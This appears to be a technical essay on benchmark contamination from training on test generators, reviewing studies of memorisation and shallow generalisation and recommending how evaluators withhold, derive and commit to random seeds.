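The gains over the base models are very large, but part of them probably comes from learning to answer in the required form. The SynLogic models scored 9.5 and 7.5 points higher than the Instruct models on KOR-Bench. On BBEH, the larger model scored 8 points higher and the smaller one 4.4 points lower. Both were 35 to 41 points ahead on puzzles from SynLogic's own generators, so most of the advantage did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

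The check for identical samples rules out verbatim copies, but it would miss a copy with different names or reordered clues. Comparing exact texts missed thousands of such duplicates in Weber's solver library. Even a perfect search for duplicates could not show how much the models gained from practising the benchmarks' own task types. Measuring that would require separate BBEH scores for the tasks that Liu and colleagues had rebuilt and the tasks they had not. Improvement on the second group would be much better evidence of general reasoning.

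There is some evidence that the training has a wider benefit. Although it included no mathematics, the larger model's score on MATH 500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 68.6% to 82.0%. But the Instruct model scored 82.2%, so some of this gain may also come from better-formed answers.

Language models can now write generators based on a benchmark's problems. For *ReSyn* (2026), He, Weir and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet one problem from every BBH and KOR-Bench subtask and asked it for keywords, then added some algorithm topics by hand. The model wrote generators and verifiers for each keyword, and 418 of these environments passed the filters. After training on 16,000 of the resulting problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on BBH and from 11.2% to 14.3% on BBEH.

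He and colleagues consider leakage unlikely because every keyword is only one or two words long. The keyword "Dyck Words" cannot contain a test question, but it names a type of bracket-matching problem that BBH tests. Claude may also have seen BBH during its own training and could have reproduced its task formats from such a hint. However, the trained model also improved from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that was not a source of keywords. This suggests the model learned something from the environments beyond BBH's formats.

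He and colleagues also cast doubt on SynLogic's BBH result. They found that Liu and colleagues' scoring had missed correct answers from the 7B Instruct model because of small differences in phrasing. Liu and colleagues reported 62.7% for that model and 66.5% for SynLogic-7B. With a corrected test and no worked examples, He and colleagues measured 65.9% for the Instruct model, only 0.6 points below SynLogic-7B's reported score. However, the old scoring may have missed correct answers from SynLogic-7B too.

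A fixed benchmark can also be the starting point for a generator. To teach Nemotron 3 Super financial reasoning, NVIDIA turned 565 expert-written questions from the SecQue benchmark into templates, filled them with S&P 500 companies and years from 2019 to 2024, and had a language model reword the results. Language models also wrote and selected the answers, so the generator had no solver in the usual sense. The final dataset has 366,243 questions with answers. The model has therefore trained on questions of the same form as SecQue's, possibly including some of the originals, which matters to anyone who tests it on SecQue. NVIDIA's main results include no SecQue score.

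### Source code as training text

Language models are trained on code as well as prose, so the source code of a public generator can end up in their training data. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues collected software projects from GitHub that had more than 100 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, and kept a random 15% of the text by size. They discarded files larger than 100 kB because most of them were data or machine-written code. A filter like this would usually keep a generator's source code but remove large files of its output. Gao and colleagues do not name any benchmark generator among the projects, so the paper does not establish that the Pile contains one.

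Training on the code for the apples question exposes a model to the template, the list of names, the limits of 10 and 99, and the rule for the answer, but may not expose it to a single finished question. It is uncertain whether this helps the model answer one, since a model can learn how a Sudoku solver works and still make errors when carrying out its steps. The code is more useful to a developer, who can run it to produce as much training data as needed. Projects also tend to include sample questions in their instructions and automated tests, and a model trained on those has been trained on actual items.

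### Questions sent to a model's provider

Many of the strongest models run only on their providers' computers, so evaluators have to send test questions to the providers. Stojanovski and colleagues sent Reasoning Gym questions to outside companies this way when they tested o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their paper contains no evidence that any company trained on the questions. Whether a provider keeps such questions, and what it may do with them, depends on its terms of service and any separate agreement with the evaluator.

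Evaluators normally send the questions without answers, but for many generated tasks a provider could easily compute them. It could also recover the template. If an evaluator sends 200 apples questions, there is a 99.9% chance that all 20 names appear at least once, and the smallest and largest numbers give a good idea of the limits. The provider can learn this without knowing the private seed. A held-out family therefore loses much of its protection the first time an evaluator uses it on a hosted model without safeguards.

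### Accident, open training and targeting

Developers can end up with the same training data for very different reasons. A random sample of a web archive may contain test questions by accident. EleutherAI and NVIDIA chose their generated data openly, to teach mathematics and reasoning. Deliberate targeting would mean choosing training tasks because they appear in a particular test, to raise the score, and then presenting that score as evidence of general ability. None of these cases clearly fits that description.

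Developers train models on generated questions because the answers are usually correct, the difficulty is adjustable, and the supply is large. Saxton and colleagues and the Reasoning Gym team published their generators partly so that others would train on them. Training a model on logic puzzles is a legitimate way to teach it to reason, but it becomes a problem when someone treats the model's score on those puzzles as if it had never been trained on them.

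Harder cases arise when a developer reports a score on a benchmark that also guided the training. NVIDIA extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval, a standard Python test, and used them to create about 15 million training problems. It then reported a HumanEval score of 79.4% for the base model. It also trained Nemotron 3 Super to follow instructions on what its documentation calls a "multi-challenge style" dataset, and reported 55.2% on Scale AI's Multi-Challenge, below the two competing models in its comparison. Both tests use fixed questions, not generated ones. Because NVIDIA disclosed the training in the same report as the scores, readers can treat both scores as results obtained after related training.

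Even a careful disclosure of overlap between generators and test tasks may leave out the tasks used in the final test. Sileo and colleagues built 50 generators for training, using the less algorithmic part of BBH to guide development and the algorithmic part for the final test. This split made them less likely to favour generators that resembled the test. They state that none of their generators reproduces a task from the development part, but this statement does not cover the algorithmic tasks, which are closer to what the generators produce and on which they report an average gain of 1.7 points. To check those tasks for overlap, a reader would need a list of which generators resemble which test tasks, along with the settings, seeds and number of items used in training.

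## What training on the generator does to scores

How much training on generators raises a model's score depends on what the model learned, so a reader could not work out the increase even from a complete list of the generators used. The model may remember particular items. It may pick up regularities peculiar to the generator, such as a fixed phrasing or a link between a question's length and its answer. Or it may improve at the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

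Suppose that a model has trained on 10,000 apples questions. It may remember that the answer for Maria with 34 and 58 apples is 92. It may have learned to add whatever two numbers appear in a question, which works on every item from the template but fails as soon as Maria sells 12 apples instead of buying them. Or it may have become better at addition in general. These gains affect different tests:

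| What the model gained | Items it trained on | New items from the same generator | Related tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of items | Higher score | No change | No change |
| The generator's regularities | Higher score | Higher score | No change, or a lower score |
| The skill itself | Higher score | Higher score | Higher score |

Training usually produces a mixture, so researchers need all three kinds of test to tell the gains apart.

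### Remembered puzzles

A model that has memorized a question can do worse on an altered version of it. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on well-known riddles and altered versions of them. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. Given the first 40% of each riddle, some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76).

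A generator makes this kind of check easy, because the program can alter its items and recompute the answers. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this with Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knaves. Bob can't be a knight, because his statement would then be false. So he is a knave, which means Ann told the truth and is a knight.

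The generator gives each of two to eight people a random statement, built from simple claims and words such as "and", "not" and "if". With eight people there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles, and about 30% of them have exactly one solution. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 puzzles of each size, or 200 for two people, where there are few combinations. They then changed one statement, or part of one, in each puzzle so that the answer was different, and tested the models again. Their memorization score is

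(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) ÷ all puzzles.

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of those again after the change, its score is 0.5, because it failed 50 of the 100 after first solving them. The trained models scored about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles in their training data, so they had memorised many of the answers.

The trained models also improved on new puzzles, and there are too many possible puzzles for memorisation to explain this. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles. Before training it solved almost none, and a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes too. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason while they memorised.

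All these puzzles came from one generator, however, so the results can't fully separate reasoning skill from reliance on the generator's regularities. One of the changes suggests that the regularities mattered: when the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the trained models got almost every puzzle wrong. The swap leaves the logic intact, so a model that reasoned from the stated rules should have handled it. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. If so, training on puzzles in which knights were always honest could only have strengthened the association.

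Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer had at least one person's role wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct. It may also have learned how to give a complete answer in the expected form. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every training answer was wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

Researchers still use these puzzles both to train models and to test them. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025), a study of training methods, trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three to seven people and then tested them on puzzles from the same dataset. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) recommends the puzzles for distinguishing reasoning from memorization. The puzzles can distinguish reasoning from memory of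 particular items, but a high score on new puzzles may still depend on regularities in how the generator makes them.

Varying the puzzles' wording removes some of these regularities. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses Reasoning Gym's version, in which the two types of people may be heroes and villains instead of knights and knaves. A model trained on that version is less likely to rely on the word "knight", though it may still rely on the honest type having the nobler name.

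### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, compared score gains on seen and unseen items. They worked mainly with Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose training data anyone can search. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on one half and tested it on both. A gain on the unseen half is the effect of same-generator training, and any additional gain on the seen half is due to exact-item contamination. As a control, they tested the model on a different benchmark from a similar field.

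Two of the three benchmarks come from generators. MuSR's murder mysteries start from a logic tree, in which facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity establish who the killer is. A language model turns the tree into a long story, and the model under test must choose between two suspects. The correct answer comes from the tree, although the story may not convey every fact in it clearly. ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 zebra puzzles. Its generator fills a grid of houses and characteristics at random, lists clues that are true of the grid, and then removes clues as long as the puzzle still has only one solution. The third, MBPP, is a fixed set of short Python exercises.

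The results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Training material | Whole benchmark before training | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR items | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| ZebraLogic items | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| MBPP items | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| New solutions to MBPP items | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

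Training on 125 MuSR stories raised scores by more than 20 points, both on the half of the test containing those stories and on the half the model had not seen. The model gained almost no further advantage from having seen the exact test items. The researchers also made "semantic duplicates", items that pose the same underlying problem in different words. They had a language model write new stories from the same reasoning trees, in some cases after changing facts that did not affect the answer. Training on these gave much the same results, with scores of 86% to 88% on both halves. A search for copied text would therefore have missed training material that was about as effective as the test items.

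Part of the gain may have come from the explanations in the training data. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote a worked solution for each item, so Olmo may have learned Claude's method for solving murder mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues found that a better teacher produced larger gains. They also trained Olmo on the non-duplicate texts in its existing training data that were most similar in content to MuSR items. Its scores were 68.6% and 65.3%, close to the original 66.0%, so similar subject matter was not enough to produce the gain.

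The ZebraLogic results are less clear. The seen half gained 11.5 points and the unseen half 6.5, which suggests that memory had some effect. But with 500 puzzles in each half, the difference between the gains is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model either. Olmo's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles, and the share was 70% or more for grids of 4 × 4 and larger. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error.

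Olmo's published scores give a rough idea of how much that error affected its results. The model scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before the reinforcement learning stage and 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the test puzzles probably caused this 4.5-point rise. They found no copies of the puzzles in the data for an earlier training stage, which had raised the score by 10.4 points, so the model could also improve at these puzzles without seeing the test.

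Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic items lowered scores on both halves by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues made these duplicates by reordering the clues, replacing categories such as colours with others such as shapes, and rewording the text. They suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles and Claude's solutions too different from the test. Training on related puzzles can evidently lower a score, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

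MBPP shows memorization most clearly. Training on the original exercises and their solutions raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 on the unseen half. Training on new solutions to the same exercises raised scores by 8.7 points on the seen half, 7.2 on the unseen half, and 11.7 on HumanEval, the control. The HumanEval gain is about twice its standard error. If it is real, the model got better at writing short Python programs, which is not shallow generalization.

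The case for shallow generalization on MuSR and ZebraLogic depends on two weak controls. The control for MuSR, True Detective, is so hard that Olmo scored close to the 24% expected from guessing, and a modest improvement at solving mysteries might not have shown up. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that have little to do with logic puzzles. The flat scores rule out a large general improvement, but they don't show that the model learned nothing useful for other mysteries or puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend controls on which the model already scores well above chance.

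### A smaller dose

A developer who does not intend to train on a benchmark would normally have far fewer of its items in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate how often duplicates of a benchmark item occur naturally. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP exercise, about 40% posed the same task, which gives a rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000, per exercise. They applied this rate to MuSR by putting four semantic duplicates of each of 125 items into a set of 10,000 training examples. Models trained on this set for ten passes scored higher on unseen MuSR items than models trained on a clean set, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B.

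The rate is realistic for a single item from a popular type of exercise, but not necessarily for MuSR. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR items in Olmo's later training data or in their 1% sample of its earlier data. They also duplicated 125 items at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. That is a lot for accidental contamination, but a developer who deliberately uses a generator could easily reach it.

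More than half of Olmo's 11.4-point difference arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The contaminated model scored only 5 points above the clean model's earlier score. The Qwen results are stronger evidence because both clean Qwen models improved during training, and the contaminated ones still beat them by about 10 points.

### How a model can master one generator and fail on another

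An older experiment shows how a model can score almost perfectly on new items without learning the intended skill. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimpleLogic, a set of simple logic problems. Each problem gives some facts, such as "Alice is smart", and some rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". The model must decide whether another statement, such as "Alice is sad", follows. The ordinary meanings of the words don't affect the answer, and a problem may need up to six steps of reasoning.

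The researchers wrote two generators for these problems. The rule-first generator picks facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The label-first generator decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, but with different probabilities. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on several hundred thousand problems from one generator and tested it on new problems from both. These are its scores, in percent, by the number of reasoning steps:

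| Training | Test | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Since each answer is either true or false, 53% is hardly better than guessing. An evaluator who tested the model only on new problems from the generator it was trained on would have concluded that it had learned logic. When trained on both generators, the model again did nearly perfectly on new problems from both, but it scored only 55% on six-step problems from a slightly changed version of the label-first generator.

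The researchers worked out by hand a set of internal values with which a model of BERT's design solved every problem, so BERT's failure lay in what it had learned. They traced part of the failure to statistical features, which are simple properties of a problem that help to predict the answer. One is the number of rules, because more statements tend to follow when there are more rules. Among rule-first problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time. The number of facts helps in the same way. A third feature is the average number of conditions per rule, because a rule with many conditions applies less often.

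To test whether BERT had used the number of rules as a clue to the answer, the researchers discarded problems until "true" and "false" were about equally common at each number of rules up to 80. On these balanced problems, the original model's score at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. Training on balanced problems raised the score on the label-first generator from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing this clue helped, but most of the failure remained.

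Removing all such clues is impractical. If a share p of the problems with some feature has the answer "true", and p is more than half, the builder can remove that clue by keeping all the "false" problems and an equal number of "true" ones. That leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of the original set, so the builder has to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems as needed. For problems with 15 facts, p was about 0.91, and the factor was 5.5. Also restricting the average number of conditions to a narrow range raised the factor to 20, and fixing the number of rules as well raised it to 55.6. Zhang and colleagues argue that logic problems have too many features like these for a builder even to list.

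BERT had to answer immediately, whereas current models can write out their reasoning first. But Pang and Wang (2026) found a similar failure in a model that does so. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that transforms strings of digits, along with an output, and asked for two different inputs that produce that output. They used RLVR to train the model on 18 functions. On six unseen functions of the same kind, it scored about 90%.

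The trained model also scored above 80% when it had to find three to six inputs instead of two, but it scored 6% on functions whose output differed in length from the input. On familiar problems, it had usually worked backwards from the output. On the harder sets, it often tried one guess after another until it ran out of space. The researchers then mixed in training problems whose functions had only one possible input for each output. A model trained on this mix did about as well on familiar problems and much better on the hardest ones, so the original Qwen model's limits don't fully explain the low score.

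Benchmark builders could mistake the six unseen functions for a reasonable held-out test. The functions were new to the model, but their inputs and outputs had the same length, as in all the training functions. *Gym-V* (2026), which tests training on generated visual tasks, reports a related problem. A model may learn a default strategy that works in one category but gives wrong answers in another, so training sometimes lowers scores in other categories.

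### Does the practice help on other tests?

The best evidence for a broader skill is improvement on tests unrelated to the generator. Stojanovski and colleagues looked for this with Reasoning Gym, their library of generators. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on some tasks from a category and tested it on a task they had left out. Scores rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. Each test had only 50 problems, repeated in three runs, so the smallest gains may be noise.

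Training on one category sometimes raised scores in another. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 24% to 53% and the geometry score from 1% to 23%. Other combinations lowered scores slightly. For example, training on algebra lowered the score on ARC's visual puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%. All these tests come from the same library, so some of the improvement could reflect its shared conventions for questions and answers. Training also rewarded the correct answer format, which the models learned quickly.

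Tests from outside the library avoid some of this problem. The researchers trained two small models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and tested them on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
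| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2 | 76.7 | 48.5 | 58.2 |

The standard error of each score is about 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH, so the half-point gains on GSM8K are indistinguishable from zero. Llama's 1.1-point gain on MATH is not much stronger evidence of improvement. Only Qwen's 9.7-point gain on MATH is clearly more than chance.

That gain is hard to interpret, because there is evidence that larger Qwen2.5 models had memorised MATH questions. If the 3B model had too, it did so before the Reasoning Gym training, so memorisation alone can't explain the improvement. But the training might have made the model better at recalling what it had memorised, at putting answers in a form the scoring program accepts, or at mathematics itself. Repeating the test on competition problems written after Qwen2.5's release would help to distinguish these explanations. Until then, Llama's small gain is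 the safer guide to how much this training helps with other mathematics tests.

Training on Pang and Wang's string problems had similarly uneven effects on mathematics scores. The Qwen model averaged 35.1% over six benchmarks without this training and 35.9% after training on only the original problems. The model trained on the improved mixture averaged 39.8%. Most of its gain came from three small contests, and on two of them one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On MATH500, the larger of the two models' gains was 1.2 points.

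These experiments suggest that practice on generated puzzles can teach a model something general, but that gains on outside tests are usually much smaller than gains on the generator itself. The two SynLogic models followed the same pattern. *OMEGA* (2025) measures more systematically how far a skill extends. Its templates let researchers control exactly which mathematics problems a model trains on, then test it on problems that extend familiar patterns, combine separate skills or require an unfamiliar approach.

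### Is same-generator training contamination?

Srivastava and colleagues hold that training on the generator isn't contamination. They write that learning general strategies from similar problems "constitutes genuine algorithmic learning" and that BeyondBench is designed to measure it. There is a good argument for this view. A model that can reliably solve any Tower of Hanoi puzzle has learned to solve them, however it did so. Students also learn by working through similar exercises, and nobody considers that cheating. For a company that wants software to solve a certain type of scheduling problem, training on millions of generated examples is sensible.

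When a model has trained on a benchmark's generator, its score supports a narrower claim. Srivastava and colleagues present BeyondBench as a test of reasoning and used it to compare 101 models. If one of those models had trained on Sudoku and Tower of Hanoi generators and another had not, the gap between their scores would partly reflect practice. It would not show which would do better on a puzzle neither had practised. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, training on 125 stories was enough to raise Olmo 3's score on unseen MuSR items from 66% to 87%. It would have overtaken every untrained model that scored between those figures, without any sign that it had become better at solving mysteries outside MuSR.

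Readers also cannot assume that all models have had roughly the same training on generated tasks. *TRON* lists several collections of such tasks, including Reasoning Gym, SynLogic and Enigmata, and developers seldom publish exactly what they used.

The size of this problem is clearest in a study of fixed benchmarks, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). The paper defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test during training, short of using the test data, and does not consider it malpractice. It covers 56 base models for which the developers' technical reports mentioned no fine-tuning after the initial training. It compares models from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to report adding material such as question-and-answer data to the early stages of training.

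To make the comparison fair, they allowed for the amount of computation used to train each model, C. Their formula for accuracy is

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here r is the score expected from guessing, c is the point at which more computation starts to help, and α is how much it helps. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models given the same amount of computation. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

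The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training.

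A further experiment indicates that the newer models had learned the test's format rather than its questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had almost no advantage under this method, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. If they had memorized the questions, they should have had an advantage under both methods.

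Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal practice. The researchers likewise propose that evaluators give every model the same preparation before a test. A generator is well suited to this because it can supply as much practice material as needed and a separate set of items for the test.

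The proposal has drawbacks. The evaluator must be able to train every model in the comparison, which is often impossible for models that run only on their providers' computers. With enough practice, all the models might also get nearly everything right on a simple generator, and the test would no longer distinguish between them. The scores would measure how well each model does after practice, which is useful to a company that plans to train a model for a particular task, but less useful to someone who wants to know how a model will handle an unfamiliar task.

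Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader objection, that developers may no longer need models to generalize far. If training covers every common task, shallow generalization may be good enough for most users. They accept this as a reasonable goal, but reply that developers should then say so when they report scores. That seems right for generated tests too. A developer who has trained a model on questions from a test's generator should disclose this when reporting its score, and preferably add a score from a related test the model has not practised on.

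## Choosing what to keep secret and when to draw the seed

Evaluators can't count on every developer to disclose training on a test's generator, but they can decide how much of the benchmark to publish. Withholding more of it gives developers less to practise on, though it also leaves less for anyone else to check.

### What to withhold

Each row of this table adds to what the evaluator withholds in the row above:

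| Withheld | What this prevents | What outsiders can still check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Exact-item contamination, if the item space is large | Everything except the particular items | Nobody else can reproduce a score until the evaluator reveals the seed |
| Parameter ranges | Practice at exactly the right difficulty | The code, at whatever settings they try | Outsiders can't tell how hard the test is or how many items it can have |
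| Some templates | Same-generator training on those templates | The published templates | Errors in the hidden templates may go unnoticed |
| A whole task type | Practice on that type, unless someone rebuilds it | The other task types | A replacement takes human work |
| All the code | Most same-generator training, with the same exception | A description and perhaps some sample items | Outsiders have to take almost everything on trust |

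In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) publishes the code that generates the private test cases but withholds the seeds. The benchmark covers 41 types of electrical engineering task, such as calculating the current in a short circuit. Each private case is a public case with new numbers, generated from a private seed. The published code includes checks that each case has a solution and that no small change to the reference solution would score higher. Trashchenkov publishes only overall results for the private cases, because an agent's individual solutions would reveal the answers.

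A secret seed does not prevent same-generator training. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 apples questions from a secret seed, and a developer trains a model on 10,000 apples questions from other seeds. If the trained model answers 95% of new questions correctly on average, its expected score on the secret test is also 95%, because the new questions and the test questions come from the same template with the same probabilities.

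Across 50 tasks in *TeamBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents work together, 72% of the workspaces from held-out seeds differed from their public counterparts in every file. Yet the average similarity was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined, so identical sets score 1. The paper therefore warns that new seeds make it harder to memorise exact values but "do not eliminate semantic contamination".

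In some tests, practising with the generator is part of the task. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 optimisation problems from AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests. In one problem, the AI system has to write a program that plans delivery routes. The system can generate practice inputs with the same tool that produced the private test inputs, because the aim is a program that does well on any such input. The test inputs need to be private only so that a program can't contain ready-made solutions to them. The rules forbid access to these inputs and allow one private evaluation per session.

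Hiding the parameter ranges adds little if they affect only the size of a problem. Pang and Wang's model did well on larger versions of its training problems but failed when the problems' structure changed. Hiding a setting that changes the structure may therefore have a much larger effect. But a developer who has the code can train on every setting it offers, and a few hundred items are enough to reveal the ranges in use.

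An evaluator who wants to prevent practice on the test's own question forms must withhold at least some of the generator's templates. A hidden template reveals more about a model the more it differs from the published ones. A hidden template in which Maria gives apples away would expose a model that has only learned to add, but one about buying pears would not. A whole hidden task type, such as the four unseen games in the competition that Mohanty and colleagues describe, is usually a stronger test because it differs more from what has been published.

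*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, is close to the secretive end of the scale, though its policy covers items, not a generator. It keeps all live items private but publishes its method, its results and some sample items, including ten to twenty grammar items per language, from sentences that the test never used. The same policy would suit a secret generator, but the samples would help a programmer imitate it. Liu and colleagues rebuilt 33 task generators with almost no access to the original code.

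Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Sileo and colleagues found serious defects in 13 Reasoning Gym tasks because the code was public. An evaluator who publishes nothing has to find such defects alone. One way is to investigate every task that all the tested systems fail. Trashchenkov recommends this after a trial with three agents exposed a bug in the scoring code that automatic consistency checks had missed.

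For a test of general reasoning, a reasonable compromise is to publish most of the generator's code but keep the seeds and a few task types secret. Outsiders can then find errors in most of the code, and the private tasks give some protection against models that have practised on the rest.

### How outsiders find a seed

Many seeds are easy to guess, because programmers often choose small numbers, dates or familiar numbers such as 42. *TeamBench* reserves seeds 5 and above for its hidden leaderboard, but its generators are public, so anyone can run them with seed 5. The leaderboard program reduces this risk by drawing new seeds whenever someone submits a system. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of agents that look up and reason about information on power equipment, built its questions with the seed 20260906, apparently a date, and used the seeds 11 and 7 elsewhere. Its developers disclosed all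 three. If they had kept the first secret, someone who suspected a date could have tried every day of the past 30 years, about 11,000 seeds, in roughly a second.

Seeds described as "held out" may still be public. *Sophon* (2026), a generated test of spatial reasoning for models that read images, uses the term for seeds 42, 43 and 44. Its developers did not train on these seeds in their own experiments, which used seed 100, but they published both the seeds and the finished test. They ask others not to train on the test, require a contamination statement with each leaderboard entry, and can draw new seeds if the old ones get into training data.

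Someone who has the public code and one leaked item can also search for an unknown seed by generating an item from every possible seed until one matches. At 10,000 items a second, the search would take:

| Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 seconds |
| 32-bit seeds (4.3 billion) | 5 days |
| 64-bit seeds | 58 million years |
| 128-bit seeds | 10²⁷ years |

A hundred machines could try every 32-bit seed in a little over an hour. For 64-bit seeds, a search a million times faster than the one in the table would still need 58 years. But a simple template may allow very fast code, and using a longer seed takes no extra effort, so 128 bits is a sensible minimum.

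A single apples question would not identify a 32-bit seed, because about 26,500 seeds produce each possible wording. If the whole test comes from one seed, a second question would usually eliminate all the wrong seeds. Most generated questions are longer and more varied than the apples question, so one is often enough to identify the seed. Anyone who has the seed can then run the public code to produce the rest of the test and its answers.

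A long seed helps only if the program uses all of it. On most systems, the standard C function `srandom()` accepts only 32 bits, so a program that passes it a 128-bit seed discards three quarters of the seed. Ordinary random-number algorithms are also designed for good statistical properties rather than secrecy, and with some of them an observer who sees enough output can calculate all later output without searching for the seed.

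The evaluator can limit both problems by keeping one long master seed and deriving a separate seed from it for each item. A standard way to do this is HMAC-SHA256, a function that turns a secret key (here, the master seed) and a message (the item's position in the test) into an unpredictable 256-bit number. Someone who works out the seed for item 12 then learns nothing useful about item 13 or the master seed. This also prevents the overlaps between tests that occur when a generator creates item i from the seed plus i.

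### Publishing a hash first and the seed later

Keeping the seed private requires outsiders to trust the evaluator. Someone with a stake in the results could test models on 20 seeds and report the one that gives the most convenient ranking. A cryptographic commitment, which is a short published value that fixes a secret message, makes this harder. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) states that the commitment must reveal nothing about the message, and that opening it later to a different message must be computationally infeasible.

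A hash function such as SHA-256 is enough for a simple commitment. It turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, the hash. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that has the same one. The evaluator can use it as follows:

1. Freeze the generator, the verifier and the scoring code, and write down their exact version, the settings and the number of items.
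2. Draw a seed of at least 128 bits from the operating system's secure source of random numbers.
3. Put the seed and the written details in one file. Before testing any model, publish the file's hash, the code version and the settings in a place where the evaluator can't change the date.
4. Generate the items and test the models.
5. Publish the file when retiring the items.

Readers can then check the hash and regenerate the test. They can also recompute the scores if the evaluator publishes the models' responses. An evaluator who keeps the settings secret can leave them out of step 3 because the file already contains them.

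A short seed can also be found by brute force, even without a leaked item. If the seed has only 32 bits and the rest of the file is public, anyone can build the file for every possible seed and compare the hashes. At a million hashes a second, this takes about 72 minutes.

A matching hash shows that the evaluator fixed the seed before publishing the hash, and therefore didn't pick a convenient sample after the official tests. Other people may still have seen the items, because a colleague passed them on or a provider kept them after an earlier run.

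A published hash also does not show how the evaluator chose the seed. An evaluator could draw 100 seeds in private, test a favoured model on each, and then publish the hash of the seed that gave the highest score. Suppose the model would get 66% right in the long run and each test has 1,000 items. The standard error of each score is then 1.5 percentage points, and the best of 100 scores would be about 3.8 points too high on average.

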